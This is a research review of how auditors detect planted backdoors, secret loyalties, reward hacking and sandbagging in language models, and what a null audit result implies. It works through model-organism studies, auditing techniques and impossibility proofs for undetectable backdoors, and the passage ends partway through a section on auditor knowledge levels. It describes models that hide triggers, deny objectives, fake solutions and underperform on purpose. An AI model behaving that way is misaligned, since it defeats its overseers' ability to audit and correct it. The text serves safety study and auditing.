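# Black-box audits for planted backdoors and hidden objectives: what it shows when nothing is found

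## What auditors look for and what they are allowed to see

In a black-box audit of a language model, the auditor sends the model inputs and sees only its outputs. To test how well such audits work, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors who do not know what it is to find it. Often the auditors find nothing. How much we can conclude about a model from such a null result depends on what the auditor was looking for and how much of the model the auditor could see.

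In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned (trained further, on their own examples) three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to favour one politician. The favouritism appears only when the conversation concerns an extreme act that would help this politician and the user shows signs of holding matching extreme views. The model then tends to encourage the act. If the same kind of user brings up a different politician, it almost always refuses. On everyday requests, its output stays very close to that of the original Qwen model. An auditor who can only chat with the model and has no hint about politics could spend a week asking for recipes, code and medical advice without seeing anything unusual.

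### Hidden behaviours, from narrow to wide

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger, which can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a whole situation. The narrowest backdoors respond to one fixed string. Lamerton and Roger trained one for comparison, with an odd sentence about a sunset as its trigger, and an auditor who never types that sentence is unlikely to see the behaviour. An attacker can also require several triggers at once. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a coding model whose backdoor would need both an American codebase and a second sign, such as a company name that never appears in the developer's own tests.

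A secret loyalty is a hidden objective to advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal. The political model's loyalty is narrow, but it is wider than a fixed-phrase backdoor because many different conversations can trigger it and the harmful advice changes with the conversation. A broad secret loyalty would show in the model's behavior wherever the principal's interests were at stake.

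A hidden objective, the general case, is any goal that a model pursues without disclosing it, and it may affect the model's behavior in many situations. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an example involving reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's replies during training. The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models have 52 (invented) biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which is evidence that it was pursuing a single objective, high scores, and had not just learned 47 separate habits. An auditor quickly notices this model's odd behavior, but the reason for it stays hidden.

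A model is sandbagging when it hides its real ability by underperforming on a test. This behaviour is hard to place on the scale because the test itself triggers it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) imitated it with models that underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contains a password. The auditor sees the behaviour constantly, but a sandbagging model's low score looks the same as a weak model's.

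Other things equal, an auditor is more likely to find a broad behaviour than a narrow one. Banerjee and Aarne treat a general political slant as the easy case because evaluators can find it by asking many political questions. Yet they rank the broadest secret loyalties as the worst long-term threat, because they have in mind a model capable enough to adapt its behaviour to avoid detection, and breadth no longer helps the auditor once a model does this.

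### Levels of access

Auditors can receive different permissions, which can't be strictly ranked from least to most access. For instance, a developer might share training data but withhold the weights.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Hold conversations, ask questions, run test sets |
| Outputs and control of the prompt format | Start the model's reply, have it write the user's turn, drop the chat format |
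| Weights and activations (white-box access) | Read or alter the model's internal states |
| Training access | Fine-tune a copy and watch what changes |
| Training data | Search for the examples that taught the behaviour |
| A reference model | Compare the suspect with a trusted model, such as its version before fine-tuning |

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and activations are the intermediate values the model computes while it processes a particular text. Access can also include control of the prompt format. A chat model receives one long text in which markers show whose turn it is. A chat window inserts these markers automatically, while an auditor who can write them directly can try more kinds of input but still sees only outputs.

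The usual access labels don't capture all of these distinctions. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box, grey-box (partial internal information, such as next-word probabilities), white-box and "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code and training data. They count fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "white-box" alone whether an auditor could train the model.

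Casper and colleagues also argued that black-box access is not enough, before the experiments with planted loyalties and sandbagging described here. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. Their queries can reveal failures, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the inputs they didn't try. Internal access offers another kind of evidence. For example, an auditor can compare a model's answers to find cases where it panders to its users' politics. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence than the answers alone that the model does not treat the two differently.

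*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, the weaker form, should be the minimum for an informative audit, because black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access and show how the system behaves in practice. This is compatible with the logical point, since a minimum need not be sufficient. The evidence on whether internal access finds more in practice is mixed. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues compared auditing tools on 56 models with planted behaviours, and the best performers were black-box tools in which a helper model writes many varied prompts.

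Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies still often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access. Time and background information matter as well. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access. To clarify what that means, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from black-box queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

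### The techniques

The obvious black-box technique is to ask the model whether it has hidden aims, whom it serves, or why it did something odd, such as putting chocolate in sushi. Researchers often train models with planted backdoors or objectives to deny having them, and most of the other techniques are ways to get around that denial.

- A prefill is text the auditor writes as the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Anthropic's auditors began a reply with a fragment of a private planning note about what not to mention, and the continuation sometimes brought up reward models.
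- The auditor can have the model write the user's turn. Training against disclosure usually covers only what the model writes as the assistant, so the invented user may give something away. One AuditBench model offers Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. The users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic, which showed the auditor where to look.
- In plain text completion the auditor drops the chat format altogether and lets the model continue a passage of raw text.
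- An automated auditing agent runs whole conversations. The best known is Petri, an open-source tool. In the design that Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) sets out, a researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, and an auditor model then plays the user, simulates any software tools and rewinds the conversation when a line of questioning fails. A judge model scores the transcripts.

Petri works best with specific instructions, which auditors can't easily write when they don't know what to look for. It is still widely used. Anthropic has run it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and in May 2026 handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

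With white-box access, the auditor can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether some internal state, such as deception, is present. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require a target chosen in advance. It breaks activations down into many separate "features", which the auditor interprets by looking at the texts that activate them. When Anthropic's model wrote a recipe with a lot of chocolate, features for reward-model biases were active alongside those for cooking. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate. The auditor can also steer the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations as it writes, to push its output one way and see what it produces. The logit lens converts activations directly into the vocabulary items they favour, and an activation oracle is a second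 language model that answers questions about them.

Auditors who have a reference model can steer the model under audit using the difference between the two models' activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same random web text and averaged the difference between their activations. When they added this average back while the fine-tuned model was writing, the output came to resemble the fine-tuning data, even on unrelated prompts.

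### Four things that count as success

An auditor may be able to tell that something is wrong with a model without being able to tell what. Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to say which of five models were sandbagging. The harmless models could have odd habits, such as switching languages, as decoys. Two numbers describe performance on a task like this: sensitivity, the share of models with a hidden behaviour that are flagged, and the false-positive rate, the share of clean models that are flagged.

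Naming the behaviour takes more than finding evidence of it. In AuditBench, an auditing agent submits ten guesses at the end of its investigation, and the run succeeds if any of them matches. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean one. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent can uncover evidence of a behaviour without identifying it. One of their models fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder turned up features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

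Lamerton and Roger count the political model's loyalty as detected once an auditor gets the model to admit it, even if the auditor hasn't learned which users trigger it. Anyone who wants to know who is at risk, or to block the dangerous inputs, still needs to find the trigger.

Training can remove sandbagging that no one has detected. Taylor and colleagues restored the full performance of every sandbagging model by fine-tuning it on a single correct demonstration of the test task. The same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter to a developer who only wants an accurate test score, but it is a serious problem for an auditor who has to report whether someone tampered with the model.

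These differences also affect what a null result means. An agent that fails to name a behaviour may still have seen enough to flag the model as suspect, and an auditor can fail to find a trigger despite having strong evidence that one exists.

### Why researchers plant the flaws, and what that leaves open

Researchers can't fully grade an audit of a released model because nobody has a full list of the model's hidden behaviours. They therefore use model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known flaw. Anthropic planted a known objective so that it could check its auditors' final answers.

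A test on a model organism means little unless the organism meets some conditions. The planted behaviour must appear only with the trigger. Taylor and colleagues required each planted sandbagger to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test, to prove that it had the ability. The model should also not confess when first asked, as Anthropic's did until further training stopped it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, add that the procedure must leave the model's general abilities intact and its outputs natural. By their count, all eleven earlier projects they compared had measured whether the behaviour was present, but none had fully measured whether the model could still hold a decent conversation. The omission can distort an audit. One released organism, trained to decide on car purchases with a single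 "yes" or "no", gives no explanation when asked for its reasons, and an auditor could mistake this damage for concealment.

The training method matters for white-box results too. Minder and colleagues gave an auditing agent the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in the activations, and it identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, so the agent's success came partly from how researchers had built the models. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven methods to train the same behaviours into models, kept the behaviours' strength roughly equal, and still found large differences in how easily white-box tools could read them. Training can also make white-box tools look less effective. Among 19 model organisms,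 Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens did worse on the ones whose general abilities had declined most.

Tests on model organisms may make black-box audits look better or worse than they are, and it is hard to say which. Taylor and colleagues trained models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might, and such models may be harder to catch than ones that go wrong by accident. A real sandbagger that reasoned about its strategy in writing might give itself away, or it might adapt to the auditor and be even harder to catch. A detection rate measured on organisms therefore does not transfer to released models, nor can it be used to estimate how many of them have hidden behaviours. When an audit misses an organism, the miss shows only that at least one model has a behaviour that this audit, run in this way, failed to find.

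## How much a failed search can tell: probability and proofs

We can use elementary probability to calculate how much a null result should lower our suspicion of a model. The calculation needs the audit's sensitivity, s, its false-positive rate, f, and the prior, p, which is the auditor's estimate, before starting, of the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour. Nobody knows these numbers well for language models, and several mathematical results suggest that the sensitivity of a black-box audit can be very low for some kinds of behaviour.

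### From a null result to a probability

Imagine an auditor who tests a large number of models. A share p of them have a hidden behaviour, and the audit misses a share 1 − s of those, so p(1 − s) of all the models have a hidden behaviour and still pass. The clean models make up a share 1 − p. The audit passes 1 − f of them, which adds another (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, given that it passed, is the first group divided by the two groups together:

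P(present after a null result) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the prior probability that a model has a hidden behaviour is 10% and the audit never accuses a clean model, so f = 0. A null result then lowers the probability to 9.5% if the audit catches 5% of hidden behaviours, to 5.3% if it catches 50%, and to 1.1% if it catches 90%. The audit must catch about 91% for a null result to lower the probability to 1%.

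| Sensitivity (with f = 0) | Chance left from a prior of 1% | From a prior of 10% | From a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95% | 9.5% | 48.7% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

The columns differ a great deal, and there is no good way to choose between them. Doctors have a milder form of this problem. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, which gives the medical version of the formula, treats the sensitivity of a test as reliably known and only the prevalence of the disease as uncertain. In an audit both are uncertain. It helps to rewrite the formula in odds, the chance that a behaviour is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

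odds after a null result = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

The fraction on the right depends only on the audit, so two people who disagree about how common hidden behaviours are can still agree on how much weight to give a null result.

When s equals f, the fraction is 1 and the null result changes nothing. An audit that flags 30% of tampered models and 30% of clean ones leaves a 10% prior at 10%. If an audit flags clean models more often than tampered ones, passing it raises the probability that a model has been tampered with. Interpreting a null result therefore requires the false-positive rate as well as the sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 50%, the same 10% prior falls to 5.3% with no false positives, 6.5% with a false-positive rate of 20%, and 9.2% with a rate of 45%. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing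 Problem*, observed that almost all published backdoor defences had reported results only on backdoored models, with no false-positive rate.

An audit has no single sensitivity, since it finds broad behaviours more easily than narrow ones. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of carrying a broad hidden objective and a 5% chance of carrying a narrow backdoor instead, and the audit catches 90% of broad objectives and no narrow backdoors. After a null result, the chance of a broad objective falls to 0.5%. The chance of a narrow backdoor rises slightly, to 5.2%, because the audit has made one of the alternatives less likely. The overall figure of 5.8% is misleading on its own because nearly all the remaining risk comes from narrow backdoors, which the audit couldn't find.

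### Repeating a weak search

An auditor with a weak method can run it many times. If each search has a 5% chance of finding the behaviour and the searches fail independently, the probability that ten searches all miss it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Their combined sensitivity is 40%, and ten null results lower a 10% prior probability that the behaviour is present to 6.2%.

Independence is a strong condition here because it requires that, among models with a hidden behaviour, a miss by the first search doesn't make a miss by the second more likely. That is hard to believe of ten automated auditors built on the same language model with the same instructions. If one of them never brings up politics, the others probably won't either. Suppose each search has a sensitivity of 5% because the method finds half the cases of one kind of behaviour, which makes up a tenth of all cases, and never finds any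 other kind. Ten searches will then find nearly everything in that tenth and nothing else, so the combined sensitivity will be just under 10%, and more searches can't raise it above 10%.

The same problem arises in medical testing. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that many repeats of a weak test converge on the right diagnosis only if the repeats are independent given the patient's true state. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* works through a screening test that caught 9 of 10 bowel cancers. If repeats were independent in this sense, a second round would raise the sensitivity from 90% to 99%. The review considers a positive correlation more plausible and recommends trying several strengths of it when there are no data. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that such a correlation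 reduces the benefit of a second test because it makes that test less sensitive among the patients the first one missed.

Repeating a search also adds false alarms if a single positive is enough to flag a model. In the cancer example, a second screening would lower the share of healthy people correctly cleared from 90% to 81%. Ten independent searches that each wrongly flag 2% of clean models would together flag 18%. An auditor therefore has more to gain from a second method with different weaknesses than from repeating the first, although it is hard to know in advance whether the weaknesses differ.

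### What zero hits rule out

The sensitivity of a search depends partly on how many inputs it tries, and for random sampling the relation is exact. If the behaviour appears on a share q of the inputs, n independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when q is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor who sees no hits in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and with no hits in 3,000 trials, that it is below 0.1%.

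Drug researchers call the same bound the "rule of three". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants, and warns that zero recorded events do not show that a drug lacks a side effect. It also advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies to audits, where a person or another model must recognise the behaviour in a transcript. If this judge notices only half of the hits, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

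A small rate can still mean many cases. A service that handles a million conversations a day could show a behaviour a thousand times a day and stay within the 0.1% limit.

More importantly, the bound covers only the distribution that the auditor sampled. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 recipe requests to the political model described earlier and sees nothing odd. The auditor can correctly conclude that the model misbehaves on fewer than 0.1% of such requests, but learns nothing about how it behaves in political conversations, and sending more recipe requests would not help.

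The bound also applies to studies of auditing. When auditors detect nothing in n independent attempts on a model, as in part of Lamerton and Roger's study, their method's sensitivity against that model is probably below 3/n, but not necessarily zero.

An auditor can sometimes get past the 3/n limit by estimating how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of only recording whether it does. Even when this probability is tiny for every query tested, the largest values in a sample grow predictably with sample size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated that growth to predict failures, such as helping with dangerous chemistry, across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. The method suits behaviours that some prompts come closer to producing than others. A backdoor that fires only on an exact trigger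 may show no such trend, because queries without the trigger can all be equally far from setting it off. The forecast also applies only to queries of the kind sampled.

### When testing and deployment differ

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, describes the mismatch between testing and deployment mathematically. A model behaves differently on a set of trigger inputs, which appear with probability at most ε (epsilon) in testing and at least δ (delta) in deployment, where δ is larger than ε. This behavior need not have been planted. One example is a self-driving car that was tested in very little snow and then sold to someone who lives in a snowy region.

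Srivastava measures harm as a loss between 0 and 1, and writes L for the gap between the model's average loss on trigger inputs and on all others. The evaluator wants to estimate the deployment risk, meaning the average loss in real use. A passive evaluator draws m inputs at random from the test distribution and sees only the outputs. Whatever estimation method this evaluator adopts, the expected error in the worse of two cases is at least

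(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The two cases are a safe model and an unsafe one that gives the same outputs except on triggers. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the m test inputs is a trigger. The evaluator then sees the same outputs from either model and has to report the same number for both. But their true risks differ by at least δL, so no single number can be close to both. (The evaluator's average error in this situation is in fact at least half the gap. Srivastava's proof takes a cruder step and arrives at a quarter.)

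Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs and half of all deployment inputs, and the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 on all other inputs. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no trigger, and the bound on the expected error is 0.11. In the unsafe case, the true risk is 0.5, but the evaluator has usually seen no evidence that it is above zero.

Random testing will eventually find a trigger that occurs in the test distribution, but rarer triggers take more queries. If a trigger appears in a fraction ε of queries, it first turns up after 1/ε queries on average. At a frequency of 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of at least one hit, and about 4,600 for 99%. The 95% figure is the rule of three, solved for the number of queries instead of the rate. At one in a million, the same 95% chance takes about 3 million queries. If the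 trigger is a sentence that never occurs in the test distribution, no number of random queries from that distribution will find it.

Most auditors follow up on strange answers instead of sampling at random, but Srivastava shows that in the worst case this doesn't beat the bound. The proof considers triggers scattered at random over the possible inputs, with no theme connecting them. Each new query then has probability ε of hitting a trigger, however the auditor chose it, and earlier misses give no clue about where to look next. With m queries, the chance of any hit is at most mε.

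The resulting bound on the error is (εL/4)(1 − mε). It is much weaker than the passive bound because it contains ε in place of δ. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing, so the risk that the auditor overlooks is small. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the bound cannot exceed 0.00025. The theorem therefore shows that clever questions do not find themeless triggers any faster, but not that an adaptive auditor will overlook a large danger.

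Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a case where the danger is large but adaptive auditors miss it. If the deployment environment has secret information that the evaluator lacks, every deployment input can be a trigger, yet no efficient black-box evaluator can tell the unsafe model from the safe one noticeably better than by guessing. This holds only if the evaluator cannot separately run the check the model uses to detect its trigger.

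### How well the assumptions fit

Srivastava's model classes are worst cases by design, and the paper states that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. Real triggers tend to have a theme. The political model, for example, reacts to a recognisable combination of topic and user, so an auditor who has started asking about politicians is much closer to finding it than one who is asking about an unrelated topic. A good guess can replace millions of random queries. The theorem applies to an auditor with no useful guess. Auditors are sometimes in that position, but only empirical evidence can show how often.

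The second assumption is that the safe and unsafe models produce identical outputs off the trigger. Trained models rarely satisfy it. For example, the bias of the AuditBench model that favours Anthropic researchers showed when it wrote the user's turn. If the two models gave different answers to even 1% of ordinary inputs, an evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference within 300 random queries, and the proof's lower bound would fall almost to zero.

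A real auditor may not be able to use that difference, though. The evaluator in the proof has an easier task than most auditors, because it only has to identify which of two known models it is testing. An auditor who has only the suspect model cannot tell which of its answers a clean version would have given differently. So the leak mainly helps an auditor who has a reference model or some idea of what a leak would look like.

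Srivastava's extension to "partial leakage" doesn't cover this case, because it still requires the outputs to match when the trigger is absent and relaxes only how much they must differ when it is present. The version for adaptive evaluators also has a mistake in its proof. The proof adds a factor that becomes zero in the original, fully distinguishable case, so the result doesn't reduce to the original bound as it should.

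The paper's positive theorem is about white-box access, and it is easy to read too much into it. An auditor has a probe that reports whether a given input has put the model into its trigger state. The quality of the probe, γ (gamma), is its sensitivity plus its specificity (the share of ordinary inputs it correctly passes) minus 1. To estimate the deployment risk within a tolerance t, with a probability of at most η (eta) of missing it, the auditor needs

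m ≥ (18 / γ²t²) × ln(12/η)

samples from deployment, and as many from the test distribution. The trigger's frequency in testing has dropped out of the formula, so it looks as if access to the weights has removed the barrier.

Most of the gain comes from the deployment samples, which the black-box evaluators in the other theorems never had. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 62,000 samples of each kind. But an auditor who has real deployment inputs and can score the outputs could run the model on them and average the losses. About 740 samples would then be enough, without access to the weights, by the same inequality that Srivastava uses (Hoeffding's, which limits how far an average strays from its expected value).

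If the auditor has to use a substitute for deployment data, Srivastava adds an error of up to τL, where τ (tau) measures how far the substitute is from the real distribution. If the substitute omits the trigger inputs, τ is at least δ, their share of deployment. The possible error is then at least δL, so the auditor has no better guarantee than the black-box evaluator.

The theorem also assumes that the probe's accuracy is known. To measure how often a probe recognises this model's trigger state, an auditor needs inputs that put the model into that state, and anyone who had those inputs would already have found the backdoor. The auditor can instead measure the probe's accuracy on model organisms and hope that it carries over. Weights and activations may well help in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to think they are enough by themselves.

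### Limits that remain with the weights in hand

Other proofs cover auditors who see more than a model's outputs. Pichler and colleagues study a detector that receives a model's trained parameters and some clean data, and must decide whether anyone tampered with the training set. If the number of possible data points is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than chance. This is true even when the poisoned data barely overlap with the clean data. It is still true if the detector can read the training set and has an exact description of clean data.

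When the number of possible data points is finite, detection requires a training set that grows roughly with the square root of that number. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the training set required for such images is impractically large. Pichler and colleagues calculate that only the smallest datasets, tables with a few columns, meet the requirement.

If the detector also knows how the attacker's poisoned data would be distributed, the task becomes an ordinary statistical test between two known alternatives, and one data point can be informative. The paper concludes that every working detection method must assume something about the adversary, explicitly or implicitly, but that such methods do succeed in specific settings. A null result is therefore evidence about the kinds of backdoor that the detector's assumptions cover, and leaves the probability of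 other kinds roughly unchanged.

Cryptographic results limit what a failed search can show even more severely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, any model can be given a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by querying the model. For some classes of model, it proved that no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor even with white-box access. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the white-box result to auditors with unlimited computing power for a large class of networks.

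These results show that a skilled, deliberate attacker can hide a backdoor this well, which rules out a universal guarantee. They don't show that the backdoors people plant in practice are as well hidden. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for instance, a score computed from weight changes flagged every backdoor in the study.

### Spotting the trigger when it arrives

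Since some backdoors are undetectable in a model at rest, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender a different job. Their defender never has to decide whether a model has a backdoor somewhere. It receives one particular input while the model is in use and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. The paper studies this as a game over a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

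1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, and may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either the original function and a fresh random input, or the backdoored function and the trigger. The defender must say which pair it is.

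(Here ε is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree.) The defender has white-box access to whichever function arrives.

Step 2 draws the trigger at random, even though real attackers choose theirs, because otherwise the defender could never win. An attacker with a free choice could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. Either function could equally well be the original, and nothing in the functions themselves would show which one was tampered with.

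The order of the steps matters too. If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing the original function, they could choose one that already has an oddity at that input and "backdoor" it by moving the oddity elsewhere. Whether or not the function had been backdoored, the defender would see a function with one oddity and an unremarkable input.

With these rules and no limit on computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. If it is d, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 minus a constant multiple of dε, or 50% if that is higher, so the defender almost certainly wins when ε is small compared with 1/d.

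The attacker's side of this result uses d inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers, with the distribution uniform over them. Changing the answer on one of them affects 1/d of inputs and gives another function in the class, so nothing about the new function shows the defender that it was changed.

When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the attacker has to pick a function that is unusual for its class, and the defender can exploit this by learning a more typical one. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on a small random sample and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. The sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably misses every input where the backdoored function differs from the original. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a 20% chance of including such an input. The defender repeats this with fresh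 samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer.

For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, so for a model with 7 billion parameters ε would have to be far below one in 7 billion. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's plain-language account of this work, argues that the condition is less extreme than it sounds. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training so that it can act otherwise later. The argument assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, in which case ordinary training would often encounter and correct any bad behaviour more frequent than this.

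The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so no one could run it on a large model. Christiano and colleagues also ask what a fast defender can do. They call a class of functions efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can closely approximate any function in it from random examples. Every such class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the fast learner in the voting scheme. In an idealised model of computation, at least, they show that some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable.

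Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence takes less computation than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input seldom reaches a very deep leaf in a tree of moderate size. A backdoor that affects very few inputs requires a very deep leaf, in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender therefore checks how deep the given input went and flags it if it went too deep. This takes one evaluation of the tree and no examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it depends on how the function reached its answer. They would like more such defences but know of few, and Thomas Read found a counterexample showing that one obvious version for logical formulas fails.

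Christiano and colleagues prove that, under two cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence exists for a class as rich as polynomial-size Boolean circuits. These are networks of simple logic gates in which the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and they are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and of indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no fast algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Under these assumptions, even a fast defender who has the full circuit and the trigger can barely do better than guess.

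The positive results in the game don't strengthen a null result from an audit, because the defender in the game sees the trigger and an auditor before release doesn't. The results support monitoring models in use, which can catch a behaviour that every earlier search missed.

ARC also doubts that the learning-based defence would work against a deceptively aligned model. In the game, the defender's fresh samples miss the trigger because it is random, but a model that reasons about whether it is in training would choose when to misbehave. A new model trained on the old one's answers might also learn to misbehave in the same way. ARC is more hopeful about using information from training. In the circuit construction, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger, and a developer who has watched the whole training process may have comparable information.

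### Backdoors that arrive through training data

Researchers usually plant backdoors in language models by training the models on examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted response. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor cannot be as strong as a cryptographic secret if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels on such examples. A training run that teaches a model the rule is itself a method for learning the rule, so a defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the run and recover the rule. If no efficient method can learn the rule, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

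Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule, one learnable and one hard. With the learnable rule, the attacker's model and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of trigger examples grew. On Qwen2.5-7B, both rose from near 50% accuracy with 10 examples, which is what guessing would give, to 91% with 10,000. With the hard rule, neither did better than guessing on any model, even though the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples. On three attacks from earlier literature, the defender's average accuracy came within two percentage points of the attacker's.

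This makes the worst cases above somewhat less worrying. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and the circuits of Christiano and colleagues require an attacker to intervene other than through labels. The failure of Kaneko's hard rule suggests that the themeless triggers in Srivastava's adaptive theorem might also be hard to install by ordinary fine-tuning, although the rule and the triggers are not the same.

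But Kaneko's theorem covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained them by running an existing trigger-search tool on the backdoored model. This worked as well as having perfect labels for triggers made of one or two strings, but most runs failed when ten strings had to appear together. An auditor whose search has found nothing has no trigger examples, and Kaneko considers getting them the one remaining barrier.

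## Searches by auditors who know more or less about a secret loyalty

Before they start, auditors may learn from a tip or a threat assessment whom a model could be serving, or in what situations it might misbehave. Lamerton and Roger measured how much such hints help by auditing their political models with the same black-box techniques each time and changing only what the auditor knew.

### The models

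They first checked that the models had the loyalty. On test conversations of the kind used in training, the models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters encouraged extreme acts in favour of the politician, called A in the paper, about 70% of the time. When the user held no extreme views, or wanted to help someone else, the models did not do this in at least 97.5% of conversations. On ordinary chats they were almost identical to the original Qwen models, with next-word probabilities that differed by less than 0.005 nats, where 0 means no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each conversation showed the loyalty. It agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations and wrongly found the loyalty in the other five, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower.

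For comparison, they trained another 7-billion-parameter model only on examples of the loyalty, with none that showed when to hold back. This "positive-only" model was less precise. It activated in 77% of the conversations where it should have, but also in 39% of those where the user wanted to act against A and in 19% of those about another politician, most often when that politician resembled A.

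### What the auditors knew and did

There were five levels of knowledge:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. This model may have a secret loyalty that appears only under a private condition.
3. As level 2, plus the condition: the user has extreme views and wants to act on them in the real world to help the principal. The auditor doesn't know who the principal is.
4. As level 2, plus the principal's name. The auditor doesn't know the condition.
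5. Both the name and the condition.

Level 5 leaves nothing to discover. Lamerton and Roger treat it as a ceiling on what the techniques could achieve with perfect information.

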